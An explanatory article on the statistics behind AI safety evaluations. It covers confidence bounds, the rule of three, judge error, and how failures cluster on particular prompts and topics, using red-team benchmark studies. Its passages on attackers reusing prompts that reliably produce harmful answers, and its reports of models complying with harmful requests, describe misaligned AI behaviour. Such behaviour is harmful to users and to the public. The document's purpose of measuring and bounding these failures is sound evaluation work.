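# Prompt heterogeneity and clustering in statistical claims about AI failure rates

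## From "the model rarely does this" to a testable claim

Prompt heterogeneity is variation in a language model's chance of failing from one prompt to another. Clustering is the tendency of responses to the same prompt, or to prompts on the same subject, to fail or pass together. Both matter when someone sums up a safety evaluation in a single failure rate, because the usual formulas for the rate's uncertainty treat responses as independent. AI developers publish such evaluations before releasing a model, often to support a claim like "the model rarely gives dangerous help". To test that claim, an evaluator needs a definition of failure, a set of prompts the claim applies to, and a number in place of "rarely".

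### Prompts, responses and failures

A prompt is the input to a model, and a response is its output. Language models produce text in small pieces, and the software normally draws each piece at random from a probability distribution that the model computes. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. The same prompt can therefore produce a refusal on one attempt and detailed instructions on the next.

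A judge, either a person or a second language model, labels each response using a stated criterion. A failure is a response that counts as unsafe under that criterion. The choice of criterion can change the failure rate a good deal. Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, counted as a failure every response that the judge did not label safe and coherent, which included gibberish as well as harmful advice. An evaluator who counted only harmful advice could get a lower rate from the same responses.

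Responses to the same prompt vary, so each prompt has a probability of failure rather than a fixed outcome. Broadwater and Broadwater (2026), in *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*, write this probability, the prompt risk, as p_i for prompt i, with the model, sampling settings and judge held fixed. If each response fails independently with probability p_i, the chance of no failure in N responses is (1 − p_i)^N. A prompt with a risk of 10% has a 59% chance of passing five times in a row, so five passes are weak evidence that a prompt's risk is zero.

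A claim about the model in general concerns many prompts, most of which nobody has tested. The population of prompts is that larger set, together with a weight for each prompt, for instance its share of expected use. If the weights w_i add up to 1, the average prompt risk is

R = w_1 p_1 + w_2 p_2 + w_3 p_3 + …

Three equally weighted prompts with risks of 0, 1% and 5% have an average prompt risk, R, of 2%. An evaluator estimates R by drawing prompts from the population according to their weights, collecting the same number of responses to each, and dividing total failures by total responses. The term "pooled failure rate" refers both to this estimate and to R itself.

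Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, also treats the questions in an evaluation as random draws from an unseen "super-population". An evaluator could instead report only on the prompts in the test. *New Report* (2026), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes accuracy on a fixed benchmark from accuracy across the wider universe of similar questions. The second needs wider error margins, since a different draw of questions would have given a different score. People who say "the model rarely gives dangerous help" are nearly always making a claim about that wider universe.

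### A threshold for "rarely"

Suppose that "rarely" means in fewer than 1% of responses. Statisticians call the statement that the data have to overturn the null hypothesis, and for a safety claim the sensible null is the unwelcome one:

- Null hypothesis: R ≥ 1%.
- Alternative: R < 1%.

*Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) treats the certification of a language model as a hypothesis test. The null hypothesis is that the model's failure rate is at or above a threshold, and the evaluator may claim that the model is safe only after rejecting it. The evaluator chooses the test so that a model at or above the threshold has at most a small probability of passing, usually 5%. Failing to certify a model that is below the threshold is also undesirable, but it does not put an unsafe model into use. A failure to reject the null does not show that the model is unsafe, because the evaluation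 may have been too small.

The null covers every rate from 1% to 100%, but the evaluator only has to check the boundary, 1%. Higher rates make few failures even less likely, so data that rule out the boundary also rule out every rate above it. *Risk-Controlled Test-Time Adaptation for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), a paper on models that control robots, has an example with a threshold of 10% and no failures in 50 trials. If the true rate were exactly 10%, the chance of seeing no failures would be 0.9^50, or about 0.5%. At a true rate of 20%, it would be 0.8^50, or about one in 70,000.

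### The upper confidence bound

A test gives a yes or no for one threshold, but readers of an evaluation may have different thresholds in mind. An upper confidence bound lets each reader check their own. It is a limit, computed from the data, that lies above the true rate in a stated share of repeated evaluations, usually 95%. It is one-sided because a safety claim only concerns how high the rate could be.

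The standard exact version is the Clopper-Pearson bound, which dates from 1934. Scholz (2007), in *Confidence Bounds & Intervals for Parameters Relating to the Binomial, Negative Binomial*, derives it directly from the test. Suppose that k of n independent responses are failures. For any candidate rate p, the probability of seeing k failures or fewer is the sum of the binomial probabilities

C(n, j) × p^j × (1 − p)^(n − j), for j = 0, 1, …, k,

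where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j responses out of n. As p rises, this sum falls steadily. The bound is the value of p at which the sum equals 0.05. At that rate and at every higher one, so few failures would turn up at most 5% of the time, and the test rejects them all. The evaluator can therefore reject "R ≥ 1%" exactly when the bound is 1% or lower.

The bound is the 95% quantile of a Beta distribution with parameters k + 1 and n − k. In Scholz's example, 12 failures in 1,600 trials give an observed rate of 0.75% and a bound of 1.21%. The bound is conservative because it lies above the true rate at least 95% of the time, and more often than that for some true rates.

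The more familiar formula, the observed rate plus a multiple of its standard error, is unreliable when few or no failures are observed, as tends to happen in safety evaluations. With no failures, the estimated standard error is zero, so the upper limit is also zero. *Confidence intervals*, a page in NIST's statistics handbook, gives the exact binomial method for cases with very few failures or small samples.

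The 95% describes how the method performs over many evaluations, not the probability that this model's rate lies below this bound. Scholz points out that such a statement involves two separate risks: the failure rate itself, which concerns future use, and the 5% chance that the evaluator has drawn a wrong conclusion about that rate from the data.

### The rule of three

When an evaluation finds no failures, the sum has a single term and the bound has a simple formula. The chance of n clean responses at rate p is (1 − p)^n. Setting it equal to 0.05 and solving gives

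p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is −2.996, and for small p the logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p. So np is about 2.996, and the bound is about 3/n, which is called the rule of three.

For n = 300 the rule gives 3/300, or 1%, and the exact formula gives 0.994%. An evaluator with 300 independent clean responses can just reject "R ≥ 1%". The smallest number that suffices is 299. A single failure changes the verdict:

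| Failures in 300 responses | Observed rate | 95% upper confidence bound | Chance of so few failures if R = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.99% | 4.9% |
| 1 | 0.33% | 1.57% | 19.8% |
| 2 | 0.67% | 2.08% | 42.2% |

With one failure, the evaluator would need 473 responses to bring the bound below 1%. A test of 300 responses that allows no failures would also usually reject a model with a true failure rate of 0.5%, half the threshold, because such a model gets through 300 responses without a failure only 22% of the time.

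Medical researchers have used the rule for decades. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, offered it as a reminder to surgeons reporting series of operations with no deaths or complications. They credit the formula to Hanley, whose 1983 paper with Lippman-Hand is the usual reference, though *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a review of drug-safety methods, traces its first discussion in the medical literature to 1975. Some people instead assume that the next trial will be the first failure and put the rate at 1/(n + 1). That is defensible as an estimate, but Scholz shows that as an upper bound it has only about 63% confidence.

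### Clean results and rare harm

A 1% threshold is loose for harms such as help with a weapon. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, asks how much one can conclude from a clean result when the harm is much rarer. (Red-teaming is testing by people or programs that try to provoke failures.) The paper's running example is a test on AdvBench, a public set of 520 harmful prompts, in which the model responds once to each prompt and never fails.

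Kaur compares a harm rate of 0.1% with one of 0.05%, the kind of halving often announced in safety reports. The probability that a model gets through 520 independent prompts without a failure is 59% at the higher rate and 77% at the lower. Dividing the first probability by the second gives a likelihood ratio of 0.77, the factor by which a result of no failures should multiply the odds of the higher rate against the lower. A ratio of 1 would be no evidence either way. Someone who began with even odds would end with a probability of about 44% for the higher rate.

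The figure depends partly on the choice of hypotheses, which differ only by a factor of two. The same result of zero failures favours 0.05% over 1% by more than a hundred to one. But the test still distinguishes poorly between low rates when the hypotheses are further apart. Even when 0.1% is compared with a model that never fails, the ratio only drops to 0.59.

Kaur still sees some use for benchmarks. Finding no failures in 520 prompts gives an upper confidence bound of 0.57% on the failure rate, which is informative if the threshold is 1% but of little help if it is 0.1%. If the true failure rate equals the threshold, keeping the chance of seeing no failures below 5% requires 299 prompts at 1%, 2,995 at 0.1% and 29,956 at 0.01%, so the number of prompts needed is roughly inversely proportional to the threshold.

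Higher stakes require still more prompts. If deploying an unsafe model would be a hundred times as bad as an unnecessary delay, and the two hypotheses start at even odds, Kaur calculates that a clean result must reach a likelihood ratio of 0.01 to justify deployment. The evaluator then needs 915 clean prompts to distinguish a 1% failure rate from a 0.5% rate, and 9,204 to distinguish 0.1% from 0.05%.

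### What the formulas assume

All these numbers depend on three assumptions: the responses are independent, the prompts come from the population the claim is about, and the labels are correct.

Labels are often wrong. When one of the two researchers scored 200 responses without seeing the automated judge's verdicts, Broadwater and Broadwater found agreement on 80% of them, and the judge had caught 76% of the responses that the human counted as failures. Feng and colleagues give the correction. If a judge flags a share TPR of true failures and a share FPR of acceptable responses, a true rate R shows up as a flagged rate of

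FPR + (TPR − FPR) × R.

If a judge catches 76% of failures and never raises a false alarm, a true failure rate of 1% looks like 0.76%. In that case, 300 responses without a flag support only a bound of about 1.3%, and the evaluator would need 393 to support a bound of 1%. False alarms make a model look worse than it is. A judge that wrongly flags 1% of acceptable responses would flag about three in 300 from a perfectly safe model, which would then fail the test. Feng and colleagues use a small set of human labels to estimate the share of failures the judge catches and the share of acceptable responses it wrongly flags, then make the test stricter to allow for the error in those estimates.

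The prompts are a harder problem, because no formula can correct for a sample from the wrong population. Kaur compared two benchmarks, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 real user queries. On a standard measure of text similarity, benchmark prompts scored 0.18 when compared with each other and 0.057 when compared with the queries. Finding no failures on a benchmark therefore doesn't set an upper bound on the failure rate in ordinary use unless the evaluator can argue that the two are linked. The queries came from ordinary users, as Kaur notes, so the comparison doesn't show how closely the benchmarks resemble real attacks.

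Prompt heterogeneity and clustering cast doubt on the assumption that responses are independent. Broadwater adopts this assumption as a practical approximation and warns that correlation between repeated responses, for example from shared server conditions, would make the stated uncertainty too small. A more basic problem arises when an evaluator pools several responses to each of several prompts. Even if repeated responses to one prompt are independent given that prompt's risk of failure, they share that risk, so one failure makes another on the same prompt more likely. Miller notes that a standard error that treats the pooled responses as independent is therefore wrong. Clustered standard errors are one remedy.

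A reported failure rate can depend heavily on whether it counts prompts or responses. According to Kaur, Anthropic's model card for Claude 2 reported four failing prompts out of 328, with five sampled responses to each prompt. The 95% confidence interval for the per-prompt failure rate is 0.33% to 3.09%. The per-response rate is closer to what users encounter, but it can't be calculated because the card did not give the number of failing responses out of the 1,640 sampled. It did report that about half of the responses to one flagged prompt were failures.

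The binomial formulas remain valid when risk varies across prompts, provided the evaluator draws 300 prompts independently from the population and takes one response to each. Each response then fails independently with probability R. Writing prompts from a few templates or taking repeated responses to the same prompt breaks this independence. In the extreme case, each prompt either always produces a failure or never does. An evaluator who draws 30 such prompts and collects ten responses to each has 300 responses but only 30 independent observations. If none of the 300 responses fails, the correct upper confidence bound is 9.5%, compared with 0.99% from the formula for 300 independent responses.

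## What a low pooled failure rate leaves open

The pooled failure rate is an average over prompts, so it does not show how the risk of failure is spread across them. A model that fails occasionally on every prompt can have the same rate as one that fails every time on a few prompts and never on the rest. An evaluator who collects one response per prompt cannot use the pass and fail labels to tell these models apart, however many prompts the test includes.

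### Two models with the same rate

Take two imaginary models, each with a pooled failure rate of 1%:

- Model A has a risk of 1% on every prompt.
- Model B always fails on one prompt in a hundred and never fails on the others.

Suppose an evaluator draws prompts independently at random from the population and collects one response to each. Model A has a 1% chance of failing on every prompt, while model B always fails on 1% of prompts and never fails on the rest. A response to a randomly drawn prompt therefore has a 1% chance of failing with either model, and the number of failures in n prompts follows the same binomial distribution. Testing a million prompts would give a more precise estimate of the 1% but would not help distinguish A from B. Statisticians call this non-identifiability, meaning that two different states of the world give every possible data set the same probability.

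The result applies only to the labels. If model B's bad prompts are all about one subject, an evaluator who reads the failures may notice the pattern.

The two models would behave very differently in use. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, separate three quantities that people tend to run together when they talk about risk after release. Aggregate risk is the chance of at least one failure when each of n queries gets one response. Worst-query risk is the highest prompt risk among the n queries. Behavior frequency is the share of queries whose risk exceeds a chosen threshold. For 1,000 random prompts, models A and B have the same aggregate risk and differ on everything else:

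| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled failure rate | 1% | 1% |
| Chance of at least one failure, one response per prompt | 99.996% | 99.996% |
| Highest prompt risk among the 1,000 | 1% | 100%, almost certainly |
| Share of prompts with a risk above 50% | 0% | 1% |
| Chance that a prompt that failed once fails again | 1% | 100% |

### What a second response adds

Suppose the evaluator collects two responses to each prompt. A prompt with risk p fails both times with probability p², so the expected share of prompts that fail twice is the average of p² over the population.

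| Outcome for one prompt | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Both responses fail | 0.01% | 1% |
| One fails and one passes | 1.98% | 0% |
| Both pass | 98.01% | 99% |

A single prompt with one failure and one pass rules out model B. If the evaluator tests 300 prompts twice each, model A has a 99.8% chance of passing once and failing once on at least one of them.

In general, the average of p² equals R² plus the variance of prompt risk, so the amount by which the rate of double failures exceeds R² estimates how much risk varies between prompts. *Learning Populations of Parameters* (Tian, Kong and Valiant, 2017) illustrates this with a large set of coins, each flipped twice. If about a quarter of the coins land heads twice, a quarter land tails twice, and the rest land one of each, then nearly all the coins must be close to fair, even though two flips give almost no information about any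 one coin.

Two responses per prompt are enough to choose between A and B, but not to recover the distribution of risk in general. Tian and colleagues show that t responses per prompt carry information only about the first t moments of the distribution, which are the averages of p, p² and so on up to p^t, so two models with the same averages can't be told apart with t responses per prompt. Suppose model C has a risk of 50% on 2% of prompts and zero on the others, while model D always fails on about 0.5% of prompts and has a risk of about 0.5% on the rest. Both have a pooled rate of 1%, and with two responses per prompt both fail twice on 0.5% of prompts and once on 1%. A third response separates them, because model C fails all three times on 0.25% of prompts and model D on 0.50%. *Convergence of de Finetti's mixing measure in latent structure models* (2020) shows more generally that if prompts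 fall into k risk levels, an evaluator needs 2k − 1 responses per prompt to recover the levels and their shares.

Vinayak, Kong and colleagues (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Learning Populations of Parameters*, trace this problem to the psychologist F. M. Lord, who in the 1960s wanted to know how ability was distributed among people who had each taken a short test. They measure the error of an estimated distribution by the average distance its risks would have to move to match the true ones. With t responses per prompt, no method can guarantee an expected error below 1/(4t), even with unlimited prompts, and maximum likelihood comes within a constant factor of that limit.

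For five responses, the limit on the estimate's error is 5 percentage points. That guarantee is of little use for a model that rarely fails. Models A and B differ by only 1.98 points on the same measure, so an estimate could be well within 5 points of the truth and still fail to distinguish them.

### What the pooled rate rules out

The pooled rate does limit how many prompts can be very risky. Let s be the share of the population with a prompt risk of at least t. Those prompts contribute at least s × t to the average, and the others can't contribute less than zero. So R ≥ s × t, and therefore

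s ≤ R / t.

This is Markov's inequality. For a pooled rate of 1% it gives:

| Prompt risk of at least | Largest possible share of prompts |
|---|---|
| 5% | 20% |
| 10% | 10% |
| 50% | 2% |
| 100% | 1% |

Model B reaches the limit in the last row and model C reaches the one above it, so R alone can't give a tighter limit. An evaluator who has only an upper confidence bound on R can use it in place of R at the same confidence level. For instance, after 300 independent clean responses, the evaluator can claim with 95% confidence that at most 2% of prompts have a risk of 50% or more. (Several responses per prompt allow a direct test of that share.) Whether 2% is reassuring depends on how many people use the model. If a service receives a million prompts a day, up to 20,000 of them could have a failure risk of at least 50%.

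The same reasoning applies to topics. A topic with weight w and average risk r contributes w × r to the pooled rate R, so r can be at most R / w. If R is 1%, the average risk is at most 10% for a topic that makes up a tenth of the population, and at most 50% for one that makes up a fiftieth. For a topic with a weight of 1% or less, the bound is 100% or more, so the pooled rate doesn't limit its risk. Most of the topics that worry safety evaluators probably each make up well below 1% of ordinary use.

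### Topics missing from the sample

So far the evaluator has known R, or had a bound on it. A real sample may also contain no prompts at all from the topic that matters. When the evaluator draws n prompts at random, the chance that none of them belongs to a topic with weight w is

(1 − w)^n.

A random sample of 1,000 prompts has a 37% chance (0.999^1,000) of including none from a topic that makes up 0.1% of the population. If the population consisted of a thousand such topics, the sample would miss 368 of them on average. By the rule of three, a sample needs about 3,000 prompts to bring the chance of missing one particular topic below 5%.

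The same rule applies to much larger samples. On its alignment blog, OpenAI describes using 100,000 samples from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, to estimate how often its models misbehave. A sample of that size can easily miss a behaviour that occurs at a rate well below 0.003%.

Collecting more responses to the same prompts doesn't help if those prompts miss a topic. An evaluator who can collect 5,000 responses would miss the 0.1% topic only 0.7% of the time with one response to each of 5,000 prompts, but 37% of the time with five responses to each of 1,000 prompts. Collecting one response per prompt gives the best coverage of topics, but it can't distinguish model A from model B.

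Evaluators can list the topics in advance and write prompts for each, which leaves untested only the topics that nobody thought to list.

### A worked example

Consider an invented evaluation of this kind. The evaluator lists 100 topics of equal weight, writes ten prompts for each, and collects five responses to every prompt. That makes 1,000 prompts and 5,000 responses, of which 50 are failures:

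| Topics | Responses | Failures | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| One failing topic | 50 | 48 | 96% |
| Two topics with one failure each | 100 | 2 | 2% |
| The other 97 topics | 4,850 | 0 | 0% |
| All 100 topics | 5,000 | 50 | 1.0% |

In the topic where most of the failures occur, the model fails all five times on eight prompts and four times out of five on the other two. Outside that topic, it fails twice in 4,950 responses, a rate of 0.04%.

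Suppose the developer claims that the pooled failure rate is below 2%. The Clopper-Pearson formula, applied to 50 failures in 5,000 responses, gives a 95% upper confidence bound of about 1.3%, so the claim passes easily. This bound is naive because it wrongly treats all 5,000 responses as independent. But even a perfect estimate of R would not reveal the failing topic. When the pooled rate is 1%, a topic with a weight of 1% can have any risk up to 100%, and the failing topic's risk is near the top of that range.

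The pooled rate is also less stable than the naive bound suggests. If the evaluator had drawn the 100 topics at random from a much longer list, in which one topic in a hundred behaves like the failing one, a second evaluator drawing 100 topics from that list would have a 37% chance of finding no such topic. In that case, the second evaluator would report a pooled rate of about 0.04% instead of 1.0%.

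### The case against the pooled rate

Critics of the pooled rate can build an argument from three premises:

- Failures concentrate on a small share of prompts.
- The people who send those prompts meet failures repeatedly.
- The mix of prompts can change after the evaluation, or an adversary can choose it.

A model with a low pooled failure rate may still be unsafe for some users, or when an attacker uses it.

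Whether failures are concentrated in a minority of prompts is an empirical question. The invented data have this concentration by design, and real models show it too. One model that Broadwater and Broadwater tested had a pooled failure rate of 7.5%, yet 73% of the prompts never produced a failure in 150 responses.

How often failures repeat for the same user depends on how users differ. If every user of the model in the example asked about all 100 topics equally, each would face the same 1% risk per prompt. If each user asked about only one topic, 1% of users would see failures in 96% of responses and the rest would hardly ever see one. Real users fall somewhere in between. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, argues that the chance of failure depends on both the system and the pattern of use, so two people running the same program can have quite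 different experiences of it.

Zhao's example is OpenAI's GPT-4o, which scored 90.9% on one reading-comprehension test and 55.2% on another. Someone with 90% of their tasks like the easier test and 10% like the harder one would get wrong answers on about 13% of tasks, and someone with the opposite mix on about 41%. These mixes are hypothetical, and the errors are wrong answers rather than unsafe ones. The scores come from *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025), which simulated patterns of use from benchmark datasets, without real usage data.

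A user who hits a failure can also reword the request, and wording matters a lot. Zhao cites work by Sclar and colleagues in which formatting changes that preserved meaning moved one model's accuracy by up to 76 percentage points. But rewording would probably not help much in the running example, where all ten prompts on the failing topic fail at least four times out of five.

Concentrated failures undermine a pooled rate most when the mix of topics changes. If the failing topic grew from 1% to 5% of use, the pooled rate would rise from 1.0% to 4.8% with no change in the model. Growth to just over 2% of use would be enough to make the claim that the rate is below 2% false. Model A, by contrast, would have a 1% rate under any mix.

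An attacker can choose the mix of prompts. An attacker who wants one harmful answer has a 63% chance of getting it within 100 attempts, whether by asking model A repeatedly or by trying random prompts on model B. Model B is more vulnerable after the first success, because a bad prompt works on it every time and the attacker can pass it on to others. Real attackers also start with prompts more likely to work than random draws from ordinary use. Jones and colleagues, who forecast failures in large deployments from small tests, assume that the test queries and the later ones come from the same distribution. They acknowledge that adversaries may adapt their queries to the model, and leave that case to future work.

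### When the average is the right number

Defenders of the pooled rate can accept that failures are concentrated and still deny that it matters. Suppose that a model will receive N prompts, and that a failure on prompt i does harm s_i. The expected total harm is

N × (w_1 p_1 s_1 + w_2 p_2 s_2 + w_3 p_3 s_3 + …).

If every failure is equally harmful, every s_i equals the same number s, and the expression reduces to N × s × R. Over a million prompts, models A and B each produce an expected 10,000 failures. Someone who knows the mix of prompts and wants to minimise expected harm has no reason to prefer either model.

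Engineers have assessed conventional software in this way for decades. A conventional program with fixed settings gives the same output each time it receives the same input in the same state, so each input either always fails or never does, as in model B. Zhao sets out the standard measure for safety-related systems, the probability of dangerous failure on demand. It is the sum of the probabilities of all inputs that cause a dangerous failure, where each input's probability is its chance of occurring in use (the operational profile). This is the pooled rate R when every prompt's risk is either 0 or 1.

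Counting failing inputs without regard to how often they occur can mislead. Zhao cites a study by Adams of nine large IBM software products, in which about a third of the observed faults each caused a failure roughly once in 5,000 years of use. In Zhao's example, removing a hundred of these faults prevents 0.02 failures a year, compared with 0.2 from removing a single fault that causes a failure every five years. An evaluator who reports a long list of failing prompts without weighting them by frequency may likewise be describing failures that almost never occur in use.

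This defence seems right, but only if the evaluator knows the mix, the mix stays the same, and failures are equally severe. It also treats a hundred failures for one person as no worse than one failure for each of a hundred people. Concentration doesn't weaken the defence while these conditions hold, but it makes the pooled rate much less reliable when they don't. In the running example, if each failure on the failing topic did a hundred times as much harm as any other failure, the expected harm would be almost a hundred times what we would infer from the count of 50 failures.

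*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI, provides some of the best evidence on how stable the mix of prompts is in practice. They took real ChatGPT conversations from an earlier model, had a new model write the next response, and used the resulting rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour to predict the rates after release. Across three releases, the predictions generally fell within a factor of two to five of the actual rates. Where misbehaviour rates changed by at least half, the method predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 comparable cases, against 7 for a set of prompts chosen because they had caused trouble before. Assuming that the previous model's rates would continue did about as well overall for GPT-5.4, the newest of the three models, but worse for behaviours whose rates changed substantially.

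Williams and colleagues also separated the sources of error. The worst prediction for GPT-5.4 was too low by a factor of 21, mainly because the simulated environment differed from the real one. With a perfect simulation, the largest error due to the change in conversations would have been a factor of about 2.5. That is encouraging for the defence, at least for ordinary ChatGPT users over a few months (the data excluded business accounts and outside software that calls the model). But an error of that size would raise the rate in the running example from 1.0% to 2.5%, above its 2% threshold. Williams and colleagues still consider stress tests necessary for rare, severe failures.

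Zhao proposes keeping the average and stating its conditions. A sample claim for a customer-support model names the population of customers, the version of the service, and the unit of assessment, which is one conversation about a disputed bill. It also requires the 95% upper confidence bound on the probability of a failure above a stated severity to be below 2.5%. The threshold is hypothetical, but a claim in this form makes clear when the evidence no longer applies. Zhao treats safety as separate from reliability and needing its own analysis of hazards and threats.

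### What a bound on the average certifies

Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, want regulators to rely on averages of this kind. They point out that laws such as the EU AI Act require acceptable risk without giving a number for it, and they propose a two-stage certificate. A public authority first sets an acceptable failure probability, δ, and the range of inputs the certificate covers. The developer then tests the system and computes an upper bound on its failure rate. The system passes if the bound is no higher than δ.

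The bound comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which applies to the average of n independent scores with a known range. If each score is one prompt's failure rate, between 0 and 1, then with 95% confidence the true average is at most

observed average + √(ln 20 / 2n).

The inequality only requires independent draws and a fixed range, so prompts can differ in risk by any amount. The resulting bound is very cautious, as Levy and Perl acknowledge. If the 1,000 prompts in the running example were independent, which is a generous assumption because they come ten to a topic, the margin would be 3.9 percentage points and the upper bound 4.9%. That would not support the claim of "below 2%", which would need about 15,000 prompts with the same observed average. Levy and Perl also discuss the aviation standard of one failure in a billion. Showing at 99% confidence that a system meets it, using scores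 between 0 and 1, would require about 2 × 10^18 samples with no failures.

The software behind the proposal avoids such numbers by assuming a narrower range of scores. In *gRoMA*, Levy, Yerushalmi and Katz (2023) tested an image classifier on 100 images from each of ten categories, scoring how well each image's classification held up under small random changes. The average score per category ran from 99.52% for cats and ships to 99.91% for aeroplanes, and they put the chance that any given average was off by more than 5 percentage points at less than 0.16%. If scores could lie anywhere between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality would allow a 61% chance of an error that large in one direction alone. Levy and colleagues got the smaller figure by limiting the range to five standard deviations of the scores on either side, which they justify by assuming a normal distribution.

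For a model like B, this assumption would be dangerous. A sample of 100 prompts contains none of the bad ones 37% of the time. All 100 scores would then be identical, so their standard deviation and the calculated margin of error would both be zero. Levy and Perl warn more generally that a sample which misses a narrow but catastrophic weakness could falsely certify an unsafe system. They also exclude deliberate attacks from the certificate and say that it lapses if conditions of use move outside the range tested.

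Even a perfectly computed certificate would only limit the average failure rate. Levy and Perl divide the range of inputs into conditions, multiply the failure probability in each by how often it occurs, and require the sum to be at most δ. With the 100 topics of the running example as the conditions and δ set at 2%, the model passes on its observed rates, because the failing topic adds only 0.96 percentage points to the sum. Levy and Perl would let the regulator set a separate risk budget for each condition, and a strict enough budget for the failing topic could catch it. But the budgets only have to keep their weighted sum within δ. A budget of 100% for one topic and 1% for each of the other 99 meets this requirement, with a weighted sum of 1.99%.

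## How unevenly failures fall across prompts in tested models

Broadwater and Broadwater measured how risk varies between prompts using AIR-Bench, a set of 5,694 prompts covering kinds of harm named in regulations and company policies. They sent every prompt to two small models, Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 7B and Google's Gemma 3n E4B, five times in one run and 150 times in another. The judge, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, counted a response as a failure if it contained harmful content or did not clearly refuse a harmful request.

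### The same rate, but more failing prompts

| | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3n E4B |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled failure rate, 5 responses per prompt | 7.50% | 0.63% |
| Pooled failure rate, 150 responses per prompt | 7.54% | 0.63% |
| Prompts with at least one failure in 5 responses | 771 | 84 |
| Prompts with at least one failure in 150 responses | 1,554 | 290 |
| Prompts with no failure in the short run | 4,923 | 5,610 |
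| Of these, prompts that failed in the long run | 790 (16.0%) | 214 (3.8%) |

The pooled rate barely moved between the two runs, while the number of prompts seen to fail doubled for Qwen and more than tripled for Gemma. Both can be true because the rate is a share of responses. Its expected value is the average prompt risk whether the evaluator collects five responses per prompt or 150, and the extra responses only make the estimate more precise. The expected number of prompts with at least one failure in N responses is different. It is the sum, over all prompts, of

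1 − (1 − p_i)^N,

which grows with N. A prompt with a risk of 1% has a 4.9% chance of failing at least once in five responses and a 78% chance in 150.

Missing most of these prompts does not make the short run underestimate the failure rate. A few of them fail by chance, and each one that fails once in five responses counts as 20% in the average, which offsets the many that count as zero. Low-risk prompts also contribute little to the rate. If the 790 prompts that Qwen failed only in the long run each had a 1% risk of failure, they would produce about eight of the roughly 430 failures in each pass through the benchmark.

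In both models, the risk of failure varies widely from prompt to prompt. If Qwen's risk were 7.5% on every prompt, about 1,840 prompts would have failed at least once in the short run, and nearly all 5,694 in the long run. If Gemma's risk were 0.63% on every prompt, about 177 prompts would have failed in the short run and 3,490 in the long run, but Broadwater and Broadwater observed only 84 and 290.

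### How risky the failing prompts are

Uneven risk could mean that many prompts fail occasionally, that a few fail almost every time, or both. The totals in the table give clear evidence of the first and much weaker evidence of the second.

Most of the 790 prompts must have a fairly low risk of failure. Since Qwen's pooled failure rate is 7.54%, Markov's inequality implies that at most 15.1% of its prompts (859) can have a risk of 50% or more. A prompt with that much risk has at most a one in 32 chance of passing five times in a row, so we would expect no more than about 27 such prompts among the 790. Seven prompts for Qwen and eight for Gemma failed in the short run and then passed 150 times in the long one.

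The totals also show that Qwen is more likely than not to fail on some prompts. If no prompt had a risk above 50%, a failure rate of 7.54% would involve the fewest failing prompts when 859 prompts had a risk of exactly 50% and the rest had none. About 97% of those 859, or 832 prompts, would fail at least once in five responses. Only 771 prompts did, so the failures must be concentrated on fewer prompts. By the same calculation, at least about 1% of the prompts, some 60 of them, must have a risk above 50%.

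The totals don't show whether any prompt fails almost every time. They would fit a model with no prompt risk above 60%, or one that failed every time on about 300 prompts. For Gemma, the same reasoning shows only that some prompts have a risk of around 40% or more. An analyst can narrow the possibilities by assuming a distribution of risk, such as a Beta distribution, but the result then depends partly on that assumption.

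Failures cluster less by prompt in both models than in the running example, where 12 prompts produced the 50 failures, an average of 4.2 failures per prompt in five responses. In the short run, prompts with at least one failure averaged about 2.8 failures for Qwen and 2.1 for Gemma.

### Whether risk follows content

If prompts on similar subjects have similar risks, an evaluator should be able to guess which prompts are risky without testing them further. Broadwater and Broadwater trained a statistical model on the results of the short run to predict failures from a prompt's text. Its inputs were an embedding (a list of numbers that represents the text's meaning) and 35 simpler features, such as length and readability. AIR-Bench sorts its prompts into 314 intents, and they predicted failures for each intent using a model trained only on other intents.

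They then took the prompts with no failures in the short run and ranked them by predicted risk. Each of these prompts had passed five times, so any difference in their ranking came from their text. For Qwen, the top tenth of the ranking contained 201 of the 790 prompts that failed during the long run, or 25.4%. For Gemma, it contained 40 of 214, or 18.7%. A random tenth would contain 10% of them on average.

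A much simpler rule did nearly as well for Qwen. Ranking prompts by their similarity in meaning to prompts that had already failed put 24.0% of Qwen's later failures in the top tenth, and 16.8% of Gemma's. This suggests that risk depends on a prompt's content, at least for Qwen. The evidence is weaker for Gemma, because ranking the longest prompts first found 16.4%. Three quarters of the prompts that Qwen later failed were outside the top tenth, so a low predicted risk is not good evidence that a prompt is safe.

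Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, found large differences between topics in an independent experiment on harmful prompts from AdvBench and HarmBench. Larsen sorted the prompts into categories by keyword and called a prompt unstable if fewer than 16 of its 20 responses received the same label (refusal, partial help or full compliance). Of 112 requests for copyrighted text, 89% were unstable, compared with 22% of 118 prompts about hacking and none of 15 about self-harm. The copyright requests received full compliance 46% of the time. The failure rate in this experiment would therefore change considerably depending on whether the criterion for failure includes reproducing song lyrics as well as helping with hacking.

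Responses can also vary by language. *HealMed* (2026), a medical benchmark in nine languages, counts how often four commercial models refused to answer open-ended questions. OpenAI's GPT-4o refused 16 times in 3,600 responses (0.44%). Fourteen of those refusals were in Swahili or Zulu, where the refusal rates were 1.50% and 2.00%, and none were in English, German, Spanish, Portuguese or Japanese. The newer GPT-5.4 refused twice in 3,600 responses, and Google's Gemini 3 Flash never refused.

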